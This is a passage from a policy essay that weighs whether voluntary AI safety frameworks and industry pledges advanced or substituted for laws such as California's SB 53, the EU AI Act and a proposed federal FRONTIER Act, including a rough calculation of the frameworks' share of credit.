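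The frameworks helped the case for a law in two ways. They showed that companies could do what the bill asked, which made it hard to call the requirement impractical, and their gaps gave lawmakers a reason to act. If every developer had published an excellent framework and followed it, California might not have legislated, which is consistent with what Malhotra and colleagues found about complete participation.

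The Seoul pledge accounts for only part of this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and SB 1047 was already before the legislature. The pledge probably helped by spreading the practice to more companies, which made it easier for the legislature to describe frameworks as normal in the industry. But the three earlier frameworks might have been enough.

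The link between pledges and regulation is weaker in Europe. The European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models in June 2023, a month before the first White House pledge. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, five months before the Seoul pledges. The pledges therefore can't be why the EU decided to regulate these models. They are more likely to have influenced the code of practice, which calls for much the same document that companies promised at Seoul.

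Suppose the voluntary frameworks raised the chance that California would pass SB 53 from 60% to 75%. Now that the law exists, the frameworks' fair share of the credit is 15 out of 75, or 20%. If the law removes 50 units of risk, their share is 10 units. But if the frameworks also led lawmakers to drop a stronger version that would have removed 80 units, they may have increased risk overall. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the frameworks' effect on risk depends as much on the content of the law as on whether it passed.

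A rule based on a pledge can also be revoked or overridden. In October 2023, President Biden built on the companies' promises from that summer by ordering developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A statute such as California's SB 53 is harder to repeal than an order, but a federal law could still override it.

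The signatories' response to the FRONTIER Act could show whether the 2026 accord delays regulation or leads to it. The Act would make a version of the accord's third layer a legal duty, and OpenAI backed it two weeks before signing the accord. If the signatories lobby for the Act in the new Congress, the accord will look more like a step toward a law. If they tell lawmakers that the accord has made the Act unnecessary, that will be much better evidence of substitution than the timing of Cruz's objection.
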